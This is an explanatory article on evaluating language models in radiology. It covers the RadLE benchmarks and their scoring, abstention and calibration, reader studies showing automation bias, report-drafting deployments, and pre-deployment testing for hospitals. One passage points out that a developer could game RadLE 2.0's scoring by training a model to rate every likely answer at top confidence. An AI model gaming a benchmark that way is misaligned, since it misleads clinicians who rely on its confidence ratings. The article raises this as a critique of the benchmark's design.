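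The classification also lists four biases that can contribute to these errors, such as favoring diagnoses that are common in training data. The test itself partly caused one of these biases. GPT-5 found two abnormal joints between bones in a foot but named only one, probably because the prompt required a single diagnosis.

A reviewer can use this list to sort a hospital's own failures, but the paper doesn't count how often each type occurred. A model's written reasoning may also be a poor guide to how it reached its answer, since models can describe images they were never given.

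### Did Gemini 3 Pro overtake the trainees?

Two months later, the lab tested a new model, Gemini 3 Pro, on the same 50 cases with the same prompt. *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model scored 51% through Google's website and averaged 57% over three runs through the programming interface (29.5, 26 and 30 points out of 50). Gemini 3 Pro correctly diagnosed an appendicitis that GPT-5 had mistaken for a different bowel problem.

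Gemini 3 Pro's improvement on GPT-5 is large, but its lead over the trainees is less certain. That lead, 51% to 45%, is three points out of 50, and the published interval for GPT-5 on these cases ran from 20% to 42%. The trainees' 45% also conflicts with the original paper's breakdown, which gives them 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays. Weighted by the number of cases, those figures average 56%, and no weighting of them could give 45%. The same calculation for GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 reproduces their overall scores. If the trainees scored 56%, Gemini 3 Pro was below them on the website and about level with them through the programming interface. In both settings it was far behind the board-certified radiologists.

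### A score that penalizes confident errors

The second version, RadLE 2.0, appeared in 2026 with 200 cases, 16 models and a new panel of radiologists. The models and radiologists could answer "I don't know", and those that gave a diagnosis also rated their confidence from 0 to 4. Suvrankar Datta, who leads the lab, told ReachMD, a broadcaster for physicians, that the confidence rating is multiplied by +1 if the diagnosis is right and by −1 if it is wrong.

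Suppose an X-ray shows a harmless bone lesion and a model diagnoses bone cancer with a confidence of 4. It scores 4 × (−1) = −4. The right diagnosis with the same confidence would have scored +4, and "I don't know" would have scored 0.

By this rule, the highest possible total for 200 cases is 800, but the published scale runs to 2,000, so the published scores must use larger weights. If every case counts equally, a right answer with full confidence earns 10 points. The Decoder reports that a wrong answer with high confidence loses as many points as a right one gains, so the bone cancer diagnosis would score −10 and the abstention would still score 0.

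The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. If a fully confident answer gains 10 points when right and loses 10 when wrong, the model could have closed the 231-point gap by abstaining on about 23 of the questions it got wrong with full confidence, or by answering about 12 of them correctly.

A different model led on each of the benchmark's three measures. Claude Fable 5 had the highest confidence-weighted score, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest raw accuracy, close to the radiologists', and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at handing cases over to a radiologist. An invented example shows how the first two rankings can differ. Model A answers all 200 cases with full confidence and gets 130 right, so it scores (130 − 70) × 10 = 600. Model B answers 160 with full confidence, gets 120 right and 40 wrong, and declines the other 40, so it scores (120 − 40)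 × 10 = 800. A hospital that looked only at accuracy would choose model A, which makes 70 fully confident errors to model B's 40.

The handover measure combines how reliable a model's answers are, how many cases it answers, and how well it passes uncertain cases to a specialist, so a model can't do well by declining everything. Training probably contributed to Muse Spark's lead, since Meta had recently cut the model's rate of invented answers by nearly half, partly by having it decline more often.

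The Decoder also reports that the open-weight models and those trained for medicine tried to answer nearly every case and were often wrong with medium or high confidence. These are the models that a hospital is most likely to run on its own computers. According to the lab, several models would have scored much higher if they had declined more often.

The ranking may already be out of date, because one of the top three models, GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, is older than the GPT-6 models. The lab plans to keep adding new models.

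### Why the rule favors extreme confidence

The rule that Datta described has a flaw. If a model has a probability *p* of being right and states a confidence of *c*, its expected score is

*c* × *p* − *c* × (1 − *p*) = *c*(2*p* − 1)

When *p* is above 50%, the expected score is always highest at *c* = 4. A model with a 60% chance of being right would score 0.8 points on average with a full-confidence rating of 4, but only 0.4 with a more accurate rating of 2. To get a better score, a developer could train a model to rate every likely answer 4 and decline to answer the rest. The ratings would then no longer distinguish a probable diagnosis from a near-certain one, a difference a radiologist would want to know about.

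Statisticians avoid this problem with scores that are best, on average, when people report their true confidence. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A model with a 60% chance of being right can expect a score of 0.24 if its stated probability is 60% and 0.40 if it is 100%.

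The rule also treats a wrong diagnosis as exactly as harmful as a right one is helpful. If an error does *k* times as much harm as a correct answer does good, and declining counts as zero, a model should answer only when

*p* > *k* / (*k* + 1)

RadLE 2.0 in effect sets *k* to 1, so answering improves the expected score when the probability of being right is above 50%. A department that considers a wrong diagnosis nine times as important as a right one should require 90%. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on weighing the penalty for an error against the penalty for rejecting a case.

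### Calibration, and the price of fewer errors

Such a threshold works only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, it should be right about 90% of the time when it states 90% confidence. Scale Labs, which runs a leaderboard for very hard questions from many fields, found that the first models it tested had accuracy below 10% and calibration errors above 80%.

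A model's confidence can help decide which cases to hand to a radiologist only if it is higher on the cases the model gets right than on those it gets wrong. Good calibration alone doesn't guarantee this. A model that states 50% confidence on every case and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish the cases it should pass on from the rest. RadLE's ratings from 0 to 4 don't correspond to stated percentages, so researchers can't check their calibration directly, but they can check whether accuracy rises with each step in the rating.

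Coverage is the share of cases that a model answers. If the model's confidence is informative, raising the confidence threshold for answering lowers both coverage and the error rate among the answers. The table shows a hypothetical model that would get 69 of 100 cases right if it answered all of them.

| The model answers only if its confidence is at least | Cases answered | Wrong answers | Error rate among answers |
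|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 31 | 31% |
| 1 | 90 | 23 | 26% |
| 2 | 80 | 17 | 21% |
| 3 | 65 | 10 | 15% |
| 4 | 40 | 4 | 10% |

At the strictest setting, the model leaves 60 cases to the radiologists, of which it would have got 27 wrong and 33 right. If it had given every answer a 4, no threshold would have helped.

A strict error limit can make a system abstain so often that it is nearly useless. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) cites a non-medical test by Xu and colleagues, in which a model checked whether objects were present in images. To keep invented objects below 5%, the model had to abstain on more than 80% of its claims. Radiology may be easier or harder, but a supplier that promises a very low error rate should also state how many cases its product will answer.

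In *Just how sure are you?* (2026), researchers trained models to state more accurate confidence on multiple-choice questions about medical images. When a threshold blocked the less confident answers, these models gave fewer wrong recommendations per 100 patients than models trained in other ways, which kept answering however hard the questions were. Buyers also need to know how many right answers the threshold blocked, since a model that never answers gives no wrong recommendations.

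Another approach measures how much a model's answers vary instead of relying on the confidence it states. Software asks one model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning and calculates their entropy, as Farajiamiri and colleagues did across different models. If the entropy is high, the software could pass the case to a radiologist. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025) studied this approach on 706 radiology cases and image questions in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*. The approach needs only the model's answers, so a hospital could use it with a commercial model whose inner workings are secret.

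But it can't catch an error that a model makes every time. In the test of 34 locally run models described earlier, the models consistently repeated about two-thirds of their high-risk errors when they had no reference material, and more than three-quarters when they had the multi-step reports. Those were text questions, but if the pattern were similar on images, most high-risk errors would go undetected.

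A confidence threshold that works on clear images may also fail on poor ones. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) argues that a threshold gives false security unless the model's confidence falls when the evidence gets worse, for example when the resolution drops. MedGemma gave answers from badly blurred images, which suggests that this is a real risk in medicine.

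More capable models don't necessarily abstain more readily. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) illustrates one case in which researchers removed the image and most models still gave a diagnosis. Only GPT-4o, one of the older models, consistently declined or chose "Unknown".

The protection abstention offers depends on who sees the other cases. If a radiologist reads every scan, an abstention mainly signals that she shouldn't expect help with that one. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports that a model's confidence affects how readers use its advice, so a confident error can still mislead her. If the model handles the cases it is confident about without review, nobody checks those errors. Datta told ReachMD that even 99.9% accuracy would be too low for this arrangement, and that a human should always see the diagnostic cases.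 He would let a model work mostly alone on tasks such as prioritizing scans and refer uncertain cases to a person.

### Hard cases and a small panel

The lab deliberately chose difficult cases, and Datta and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what the first version can show about routine practice. Neither a score of 30% on rare and subtle images nor a score of 90% on an examination is good evidence of how well a model reads ordinary chest X-rays.

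Difficult cases are more useful for testing abstention, because a test of whether a model declines cases beyond its ability has to include such cases. But the rate of confident errors on them won't match the rate in routine work. Suppose a model gives its top confidence rating to 1,000 routine cases and gets 950 right. On a benchmark made up of the 50 errors and 50 of the correct answers, it would appear to be right only half the time at top confidence. The lab looked for cases that are hard for people, not cases that models had already failed, so the distortion is probably smaller, but it would still make models look more overconfident than they are on routine cases.

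The human scores are uncertain too. Four radiologists and four trainees are too few to show how much readers vary, as Datta and colleagues concede. They also worked from single images without histories, earlier scans or colleagues to consult, so their 83% probably understates what they would achieve at work. But radiologists had picked cases with an unambiguous diagnosis, which may have favored human readers. For the second version, The Decoder mentions a panel of radiologists without giving its size or specifying whether 988.7 is an average or a joint score. A joint score would be a higher standard than one typical radiologist's score. The lab has announced a full paper.

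The first version also excluded cases with many possible diagnoses and cases that needed another type of scan to settle. A careful radiologist would often decline to name a single disease in such cases. When the woman's adrenal nodule first appeared on her lung scan, the right response was to list what it might be and recommend a second CT. A scoring rule with only "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" has no category for that answer.

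## What happens when radiologists work with these models?

A radiologist who checks a model's advice can correct its mistakes, but the advice can also lead her to change a right answer to a wrong one. Testing the model alone can't show which happens more often. Most studies still test the model alone, according to the review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026). The exceptions are reader studies, in which radiologists interpret a set of cases with and without a tool, and a few studies of models in live use.

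### Good explanations of wrong answers

In August 2026 the journal *Radiology* published a reader study by Jiyoung Song and colleagues at Seoul National University Hospital. AuntMinnie reports that ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases, a mix of X-ray, CT, MRI and PET scans. RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, a vendor's blog post, adds that these were teaching cases from 2018 to 2020. The readers chose from a list of diagnoses, first unaided and then with a suggestion and an explanation from one of two models.

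GPT-5 was right 76% of the time when given the patient's details and a radiologist's written description of the images. GPT-4o, given the same details and the images themselves, was right 27% of the time. In its summary of the study, AuntMinnie attributes the improvement to the written descriptions. But GPT-5 is also newer and stronger than GPT-4o, so an unknown part of the 49-point gap comes from the model. Testing both models with both kinds of input would have separated the two effects.

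Better explanations made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) and more likely to accept a wrong one (odds ratio 1.71). The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio is the factor by which the odds change. Suppose a reader rejects 30% of correct suggestions and accepts 30% of wrong ones, so the odds are 0.43 in each case. With better explanations, she would reject 25% of the correct suggestions and accept 42% of the wrong ones.

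Whether a radiologist benefits from accepting more of a model's suggestions depends on how often the model is right. Over 100 cases, if the model is right 76% of the time, she would accept about four more right suggestions and about three more wrong ones. If it is right 27% of the time, she would accept one more right suggestion and nine more wrong ones.

Two of the cases show both effects. A 50-year-old woman's chest wall lump was a solitary fibrous tumor of the lining of the lung. The model incorrectly suggested synovial sarcoma, a cancer. Its explanation scored 4 out of 5 for quality, and four of the five readers accepted the diagnosis. A 61-year-old man with diabetes had mucormycosis, a fungal infection. Three of the five readers misdiagnosed it on their own, but all five got it right after reading the model's explanation.

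Readers with more expertise were less likely to accept wrong suggestions (odds ratio 0.54), as were readers who were confident in their own answer (0.80). Readers also made good use of the advice more often when the model's confidence was high (3.82), so that confidence was somewhat informative.

Because the aided session came second, any improvement could be partly due to a second look at the case. *Astra* (2026), a study by the developers of a model that drafts CT reports, avoided this problem. Each radiologist drafted half the reports with the model's help and half without, then swapped the halves two weeks later.

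### Does it help to show the reasoning?

*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger experiment, in which 101 American radiologists were randomly assigned to receive no advice or one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. All of them diagnosed the same 20 cases from a medical journal's image quiz and answered in their own words.

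| Advice from GPT-4 | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no advice (95% interval) | How often radiologists adopted a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, in order of likelihood | 65% for the first | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis, with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

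The last column shows that radiologists adopted the model's wrong diagnoses about as often when it gave step-by-step reasoning as when it gave hardly any explanation. This doesn't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that explaining the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's errors. The rates come from only four to seven wrong diagnoses in each group.

Part of the gain from step-by-step reasoning probably came from better advice. GPT-4 got 16 of the 20 cases right when it reasoned step by step and 15 when it gave a bare diagnosis. When the researchers kept only the cases on which GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong in all three formats, radiologists scored 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with one diagnosis and 77.6% with no advice. Advice still helped in every format, but step-by-step reasoning no longer beat the list. In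 another analysis, which adjusted for GPT-4's correctness, step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage, so it is unclear whether the format helps radiologists beyond making the advice more accurate.

### Automation bias and experience

The best-known measurement of automation bias in radiology is an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

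The product didn't exist, and its suggestions were categories without explanations. The review describes it as plausible that fluent text makes automation bias worse, but found no study that had tested this directly. Song's results suggest that it does, since readers accepted more wrong suggestions when the explanations were better. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues, 2026) has since studied the same bias with a language model's estimates of cancer risk, but with only 20 residents and 15 synthetic cases.

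Experienced readers are less likely to be misled by bad advice, but they also benefit less from good advice. The preprint *The Expertise Paradox* describes a study led by Severin Schramm of the Technical University of Munich, in which 12 readers (four neuroradiologists, four radiology residents, and four residents in neurology or neurosurgery) worked through 40 difficult brain MRI cases. Each reader described the main finding in writing, and three models suggested diagnoses based on that description. AuntMinnie's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers, but experts not so much* reports that more experienced readers received more accurate suggestions but gained less from them. A model that works from a description can't make up for a feature that an inexperienced reader left out.

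A little training may help radiologists use these models. In *Boosting LLM-assisted diagnosis*, radiology residents diagnosed brain MRI cases with an internet search, with a language model, and again with the model after a ten-minute tutorial. They did better with the model both times than with the internet search, but the difference was statistically significant only after the tutorial. Practice may account for some of the improvement.

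Another approach is to warn readers when a suggestion is unreliable. Hall (2026), in *Diagnostic Imaging's Weekly Scan*, covers mammogram research from the Radiological Society of North America's late 2026 meeting. Mean sensitivity was 95% with a system that indicated how reliable its interpretation was, 73.3% with standard AI and 61.7% without assistance. The negative predictive value, the share of negative calls that are right, was 94.6% with the new system and 71.1% with standard AI. Predictive values this low mean that cancer was far more common in the test set than in ordinary screening, and readers may behave differently when cancer is rare.

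### Errors planted in draft reports

A draft report is harder to check than a single diagnosis because it contains dozens of statements. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (Acosta, Dogra and colleagues, 2024) tested such drafts on 20 chest CT scans with three readers, one board-certified radiologist and two residents. The researchers had GPT-4 write simulated drafts from the original reports and add one to three errors to half of the drafts. The readers edited a draft in half their cases and a standard normal-scan template in the rest. Four of the seven authors work part-time for a2z Radiology AI, and one of them co-founded it.

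The median time per report fell from 573 seconds with templates to 435 with drafts. An independent radiologist counted the clinically significant errors in the signed reports and found an average of 0.27 per report with drafts and 0.38 with templates, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The paper doesn't report how many planted errors the readers left in, but its averages give a maximum for the significant ones. An average of 0.27 significant errors per report over 30 reports comes to eight, including any that the readers made themselves. The readers therefore left in at most eight planted errors that the reviewer considered significant, plus an unknown number of minor ones. If about half of the 30 reports started from a draft with planted errors, the readers faced between 15 and 45 planted errors in total.

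The reporting software highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, correct or not. This could draw attention to an invented finding but not to a missing one. The study did not report the two kinds of error separately, so it doesn't show whether readers were less likely to catch omissions.

### Five months at Northwestern

In November 2023, Northwestern University's 12-hospital health system put into live use a model that drafts reports on X-rays of any part of the body. The model works from the images, one earlier examination and the reason for the request, and the draft appears within seconds in the radiologists' usual reporting software. It is tiny by current standards, with 125 million parameters in the part that writes text. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues published the results in 2025 in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*. The team built the model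 it studied, and several members have applied for patents.

The researchers compared 11,980 reports that radiologists wrote from drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had written before they first used the model, matching the two sets by type (chest or other). The average time per report fell by 15.5%, from 189.2 seconds to 159.8 (P = 0.02). Colleagues who didn't use the model showed no change over the same period, so a department-wide speedup is unlikely to explain the difference.

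However, the study was not randomized. Radiologists opened the draft by selecting a template, and they may have done so more often for simple X-rays. The paper also reports a total saving of just over 63 hours, which is 19 seconds per report, not 29, and the smaller figure is more useful for planning hospital staffing. The 29 seconds come from a statistical model that adjusts for the radiologist and the type of X-ray, which may explain the difference.

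Radiologists rated 800 of the reports without knowing which had started from a draft. They found no significant difference in clinical accuracy (P = 0.41) or text quality (P = 0.06). Radiologists later added corrections to 17 of the assisted reports and 16 of the earlier ones.

These checks would probably have revealed a large drop in quality, but not a small one. If reviewers count serious errors in two groups of 400 reports, the smallest increase they can reliably detect is from 5% to about 10%. The study used a four-point scale, which is somewhat more sensitive. However, all the raters of a report agreed on its clinical accuracy only 61% of the time. Corrections also reflect only the errors that somebody noticed.

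The radiologists edited the drafts heavily. The median number of word changes equaled 31% of the draft's length for chest X-rays and 63% for other X-rays. This count includes style changes, so it doesn't show how many drafts were medically wrong.

### Pneumothorax alerts that nobody saw

The same team tested whether the drafts could identify patients with an unexpected pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, who needed urgent treatment. This was a silent trial, meaning the software ran on live cases but the clinicians treating the patients couldn't see its output. Between February and April 2024, the software screened 97,651 X-rays and flagged 78. According to the radiologists' final reports, 56 of those showed a pneumothorax.

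The researchers then searched the final reports and found 33 X-rays that should have triggered an alert. The software had flagged 24 of them, a sensitivity of 73% (95% interval 56% to 85%). Radiologists had described eight of the nine missed cases as small, suspected or uncertain. The system would have produced about one alert a day, and roughly seven in ten would have been correct. These figures are more useful than the specificity of 99.9%, which is easy to reach with a condition this rare.

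The alerts could have saved time, because they were ready a median of 24 seconds after the X-ray, whereas radiologists contacted the clinical team after a median of 24.5 minutes. One patient with a large pneumothorax went home from the emergency department because the preliminary reading had missed it, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later. Since the alerts were hidden, the trial can't show whether doctors would have acted on them or started to ignore them. Its counts also exclude any pneumothorax that both the software and the radiologist missed.

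### A trial that randomized six radiologists

In *From Bench to Bedside*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial of a chest X-ray model they had developed from DeepSeek's Janus-Pro. They assigned three junior radiologists to work with the model's draft reports and three to work without them. The trial covered 297 patients in three Chinese hospitals. For each patient, one radiologist from each group wrote a report, and a senior radiologist revised the reports before the hospital released a final version.

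The assisted group averaged 119.4 seconds per report, 18.5% less than the unassisted group's 146.6. Five experts rated the assisted reports slightly higher for quality, 4.37 out of 5 compared with 4.11. Both differences have P values below 0.001, but the tests treat every report as independent. With only three people in each group, one quick and careful radiologist could account for much of both differences. The Northwestern study was not randomized, but it avoided this problem by comparing radiologists with themselves.

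The trial's most important result may be the difference in pneumonia diagnoses, which appears only in the paper's discussion. The assisted radiologists diagnosed pneumonia in 55.2% of patients and the unassisted radiologists in 36.4%. Both groups saw the same patients, so the assisted group diagnosed about 56 more cases. Bai and colleagues suggest that the drafts gave junior radiologists the confidence to turn an uncertain observation into a definite diagnosis, such as "possible bilateral bronchitis" into "bilateral bronchitis". Either the unassisted radiologists missed many cases of pneumonia, or the drafts led to false diagnoses that could have resulted in unnecessary antibiotics. The paper doesn't compare the diagnoses with later scans or patient outcomes, so it's unclear which explanation is correct.

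### A week with a locally run model in Bonn

In *Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology*, Nowak, Laß and colleagues (2026) installed DeepSeek-R1 on a server inside University Hospital Bonn so that patient data would stay there. For seven days in July 2025, 22 radiologists, 17 of them residents, could use it as they wished for ten text tasks. They then reported whether they had seen any critical errors, meaning mistakes that could have harmed a patient if left uncorrected. This too is a study by the people who built the system.

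| Task | Users | Users who reported a critical error |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a conclusion from the findings | 16 | 3 |
| Correcting and improving a report | 18 | 2 |
| Putting a CT report into a standard structure | 5 | 1 |
| Suggesting diagnosis codes | 9 | 1 |
| Correcting grammar and style | 13 | 0 |
| Applying radiology guidelines | 10 | 0 |
| Writing a follow-up report | 7 | 0 |
| Simplifying a report for patients | 7 | 0 |
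| Writing an email | 5 | 0 |
| Translating | 2 | 0 |

Nowak and colleagues conclude that the model is safer reworking existing text than producing new content. That is plausible, and users also rated drafted conclusions lowest for quality. But the numbers are too small to rank the tasks. Only two people tried translation, so the lack of reported errors there means very little. The table also counts users instead of outputs, so someone who saw errors in 50 drafts counts the same as someone who saw an error in one.

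The radiologists' own reports were the only check, so the count leaves out the errors they didn't notice, which are the most likely to reach a patient. The hospital has since made the system available to its more than 10,000 employees.

### Faster reports, and perhaps fewer errors

Other studies have measured time under less realistic conditions. Applied Radiology's *AI-Generated Radiology Reports Show Promise in Reducing Reading Times* (2025) describes a study at Mass General Brigham in Boston, in which five radiologists reviewed drafts for 756 publicly available chest X-rays. The drafts came from a research model from the company Kakao Brain. The average time fell from 25.8 seconds to 19.3 during the experiment. According to the article, the radiologists had drafts throughout, so the fall reflects growing familiarity with the tool and doesn't show how much time a draft saves.

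The share of drafts that the radiologists accepted without changes rose from 54.6% to 60.2%. Applied Radiology interprets this as growing trust, but the increase doesn't show whether the drafts deserved it. The radiologists could have become better at recognizing good drafts or started checking less carefully. They found 68.9% of the drafts acceptable when the X-ray was normal and 52.6% when it showed disease, so the drafts were less useful for the patients who most needed an accurate report.

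*NV-Reason-CT* (2026), written by the developers of a CT model, reports a larger time saving. Radiologists said they took an average of 26 minutes to interpret a scan and write the report without the model and 13 minutes with it. The developers describe these results as preliminary perceptions and say that accuracy and safety need separate evaluation.

Two much larger sets of results appeared around the radiology meeting in late 2026, both with commercial links. The first is in *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring* (Hall, 2026), an interview in which radiologist Nina Kottler discusses research based on eight million reports. Hall reports that AI drafts improved efficiency by 20% for CT and about 31% for X-rays. The interview page is tagged "Mosaic Clinical Technologies", the name of a company that develops such software. With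 eight million reports, the gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but even a sample this large can mislead if radiologists use the drafts mainly for easier scans.

On November 30, the company Aidoc released a preliminary study of First Read, its investigational software for drafting radiology reports. Imaging Technology News' *New Study Examines Radiologist Interpretation Quality With First Read AI* (2026) reports that specialist radiologists reviewed more than 20,000 cases without knowing which reports had been written with the software. They found discrepancies that were probably clinically important in 2.4% of the CT reports written with First Read and 4.4% of those written without it. For chest X-rays, the figures were 3.3% and 4.8%.

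If the software caused these differences, it would prevent one important discrepancy for about every 50 CT reports and every 67 X-ray reports. This is the most encouraging evidence so far that drafts can reduce errors as well as save time, and it comes from a far larger review than Northwestern's. But it is a company's own study, and the reports written with First Read may have come from easier cases or better radiologists. An independent team should repeat the study with cases assigned at random.

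### Reports rewritten for patients

Some hospitals are testing models that rewrite radiology reports in plain language for patients. Patients can't check a simplified report against the images, so errors matter more than in a draft for a radiologist. A trial at the Technical University of Munich alternately assigned 200 cancer patients to receive either a standard CT report or one simplified by Llama 3.3 70B. According to The ASCO Post's *AI Simplifies Patients' Comprehension of CT Reports—but Errors Are Possible* (2025), the median reading time was two minutes for the simplified reports and seven for the standard ones, and patients said the simplified reports were much easier to understand.

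Radiologists had to review every simplified report, and they found factual errors in 6%, omissions in 7% and inappropriate additions in 3%. According to the ASCO Post, 4% were severe for both errors and omissions. This must mean 4% of all the reports, because there were only about 100, and 4% of the six or seven faulty ones would be less than one. More than half of the reports with factual errors would then have had a severe one. The review was essential because patients who said they understood a report well could still have believed something false.

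Another tool, Rads-Lit, uses an OpenAI model to rewrite findings at the reading level of a ten-year-old. In *Development, optimization, and preliminary evaluation of a novel artificial intelligence tool*, two radiologists judged its output accurate 85% of the time. The two percentages aren't comparable, because the studies used different texts and standards, but neither supports sending such reports to patients unchecked.

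### The outcomes that few studies measured

Nearly all the studies of drafting measured time, which reporting software can record automatically. Many also measured how much radiologists edited the drafts, or how highly other radiologists rated the final reports. These outcomes matter to a busy department, but time and edits don't show whether radiologists checked the drafts against the scans, because a radiologist who accepts a draft without looking at the scan would save the most time and make the fewest edits.

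Missed findings are much harder to count, because somebody has to use a biopsy, a later scan or a panel of experts to establish what the scan showed. The planted errors, the Northwestern peer review and Aidoc's discrepancy rates come closest to such a count, but they all depend on human reviewers, who can overlook the same findings.

Even fewer studies report harm to patients, and those that do usually rely on opinion. In *Comparison of AI-generated radiology impressions*, Phadke, Suresh and colleagues (2026) had ten clinicians compare model-drafted and human-written impressions for 200 CT scans of cancer patients. The study comes largely from Rad AI, which makes one of the drafting models. The clinicians rated the risk of harm as very low for every type of impression. But raters of the same impressions agreed about correctness no more often than expected by chance, which makes their low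 ratings for harm less reassuring. Phadke and colleagues acknowledge that such judgments may underestimate rare but serious failures.

The studies of live use at Northwestern, in Bonn and in the three Chinese hospitals didn't follow patients to see whether anyone received a late diagnosis or the wrong treatment because of a draft. Such follow-up is possible, and Hall describes an example from research on a different kind of AI, which identified women at high risk of breast cancer despite a negative mammogram. Researchers followed the women for 27 months and counted the cancers that doctors had failed to catch early. There were 4.8 per 1,000 among women who had an additional MRI and 26.1 per 1,000 among those who didn't.

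Two trials under way will add better evidence about drafts, but probably little about harm. FindATrial's *Improving radiology report writing with artificial intelligence* lists a randomized trial at Union Hospital in Wuhan, where several researchers from the six-radiologist trial work. The planned enrollment is 100 radiologists, which would largely solve the earlier trial's problem of tiny groups. The stated aim is to compare the quality of reports written with and without the software.

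The other trial, AI-REPORT, tests drafts of chest CT reports, and its main results are due after December 2026. Syfrah's *Evaluating a Text-Prompt AI Assistant for Chest CT Scans (AI-REPORT Study)* (2026) describes two phases. In the first, radiologists will interpret the same past cases with and without drafts, in random order. In the second, they will use the drafts in routine work. The developer, United Imaging Intelligence, is a collaborator, and two of the study's three directors work there. The summary for the public lists time saved as a main measure, but neither registered primary outcome measures time.

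For one of those outcomes, which is new and useful, independent clinicians will rate every radiologist's edits from 1 (minimal changes) to 5 (corrections that prevented wrong or delayed treatment). The ratings will show how often a draft would have been dangerous if nobody had checked it. They won't count dangerous errors that radiologists left in, because only edits are rated.

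## What evidence should a hospital have before deployment?

Few published studies show whether a language model's suggestions harm patients, so a hospital that wants to use a model has to collect some of the evidence itself. It should run the cheapest and safest tests first, and expose patients to the tool only if those tests reveal no reason to stop.

Suppose a department is considering using a text-only tool on 10,000 CT scans of the chest and abdomen a year. After a radiologist dictates her findings, the tool lists up to three possible diagnoses before she writes the impression. The figures here are invented, but the calculations would work the same way for a real department.

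### A written purpose and a fixed version

Before any testing, the department should write down who may use the tool, on which scans and for which decisions. For example, it might allow radiologists and supervised residents to use the tool on non-urgent scans of adults, after they have recorded their own findings. These rules determine which cases belong in the tests. They also make it harder for staff to start using a tool tested on adults in the children's ward without anyone deciding that they should.

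University Hospital Bonn did this for the locally run model described earlier. Nowak and colleagues specified that it would help with radiology text and would not make clinical decisions on its own. The board, the data protection and information security officers, the compliance department and the works council, which represents employees, reviewed the plan. Staff had to complete a course on AI before they could log in.

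The department also has to record which version of the whole system it is testing. *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, by the law firm Crowell & Moring, points out that a product can change through its prompts, retrieval method or safety filters as well as its underlying model. The contract should therefore let the hospital keep one version of the whole system for an agreed period and require the vendor to give notice of any change. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through regulatory review, advises product makers to negotiate similar terms with their own model suppliers.

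None of this paperwork shows that the tool is accurate. But without it, nobody could say which product the later results apply to.

### A benchmark to rule out weak tools

A benchmark takes a day or two and puts no patient at risk. The department should run it on the product as its radiologists would use it, with the supplier's prompts and reference material. A published score for the underlying model may not apply to the product. The questions should have no answer options, because the tool won't have any in practice. (For a tool that takes images, the department should also repeat the test with the images removed.)

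A very low benchmark score is a good reason to stop evaluating a model, but a high score only justifies moving on to the next test. Medical Device Network reports that the FDA similarly thinks static benchmarks and retrospective tests can establish a baseline but aren't designed to predict how a device will behave in changing, real-world conditions.

### Three thousand consecutive local cases

The department can then test the tool on its own past scans. It should include every eligible scan from a set period, because anyone who hand-picks cases tends to leave out the ambiguous ones and those with no clinical history. The tool receives the findings section of each report but not the impression.

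The number of cases depends on how precisely the department wants to know the rate of serious errors. If it expects a rate *p* and wants a 95% margin of error of *d* either way, it needs about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

For a rate of 2% and a margin of half a percentage point, *n* is 3.84 × 0.02 × 0.98 / 0.005², or about 3,000 cases. If the department found about 60 serious errors, as expected, it could conclude that the true rate is probably between 1.5% and 2.5%. A margin of one point would take about 750 cases, and a quarter of a point about 12,000. The formula assumes independent cases, so the department should use one scan per patient.

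Even a test on 3,000 cases provides little evidence about small groups. If 100 of the patients have had an organ transplant and the tool makes no serious errors on their scans, its true rate of serious errors for transplant patients could still be about 3%, by the rule of three.

The reference standard is the method for deciding what each patient really had. The original impression is a poor choice on its own, because the radiologist may have been wrong. Biopsy or surgical findings are better where they exist. For other patients, the department can use later scans and the course of the illness, so it should choose test scans that are at least six months old to leave time for follow-up. Where doubt remains, two radiologists who haven't seen the tool's output can review the full record independently, with a third to settle disagreements. The department should report how many cases stay unresolved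 and not drop them, because they are probably among the hardest.

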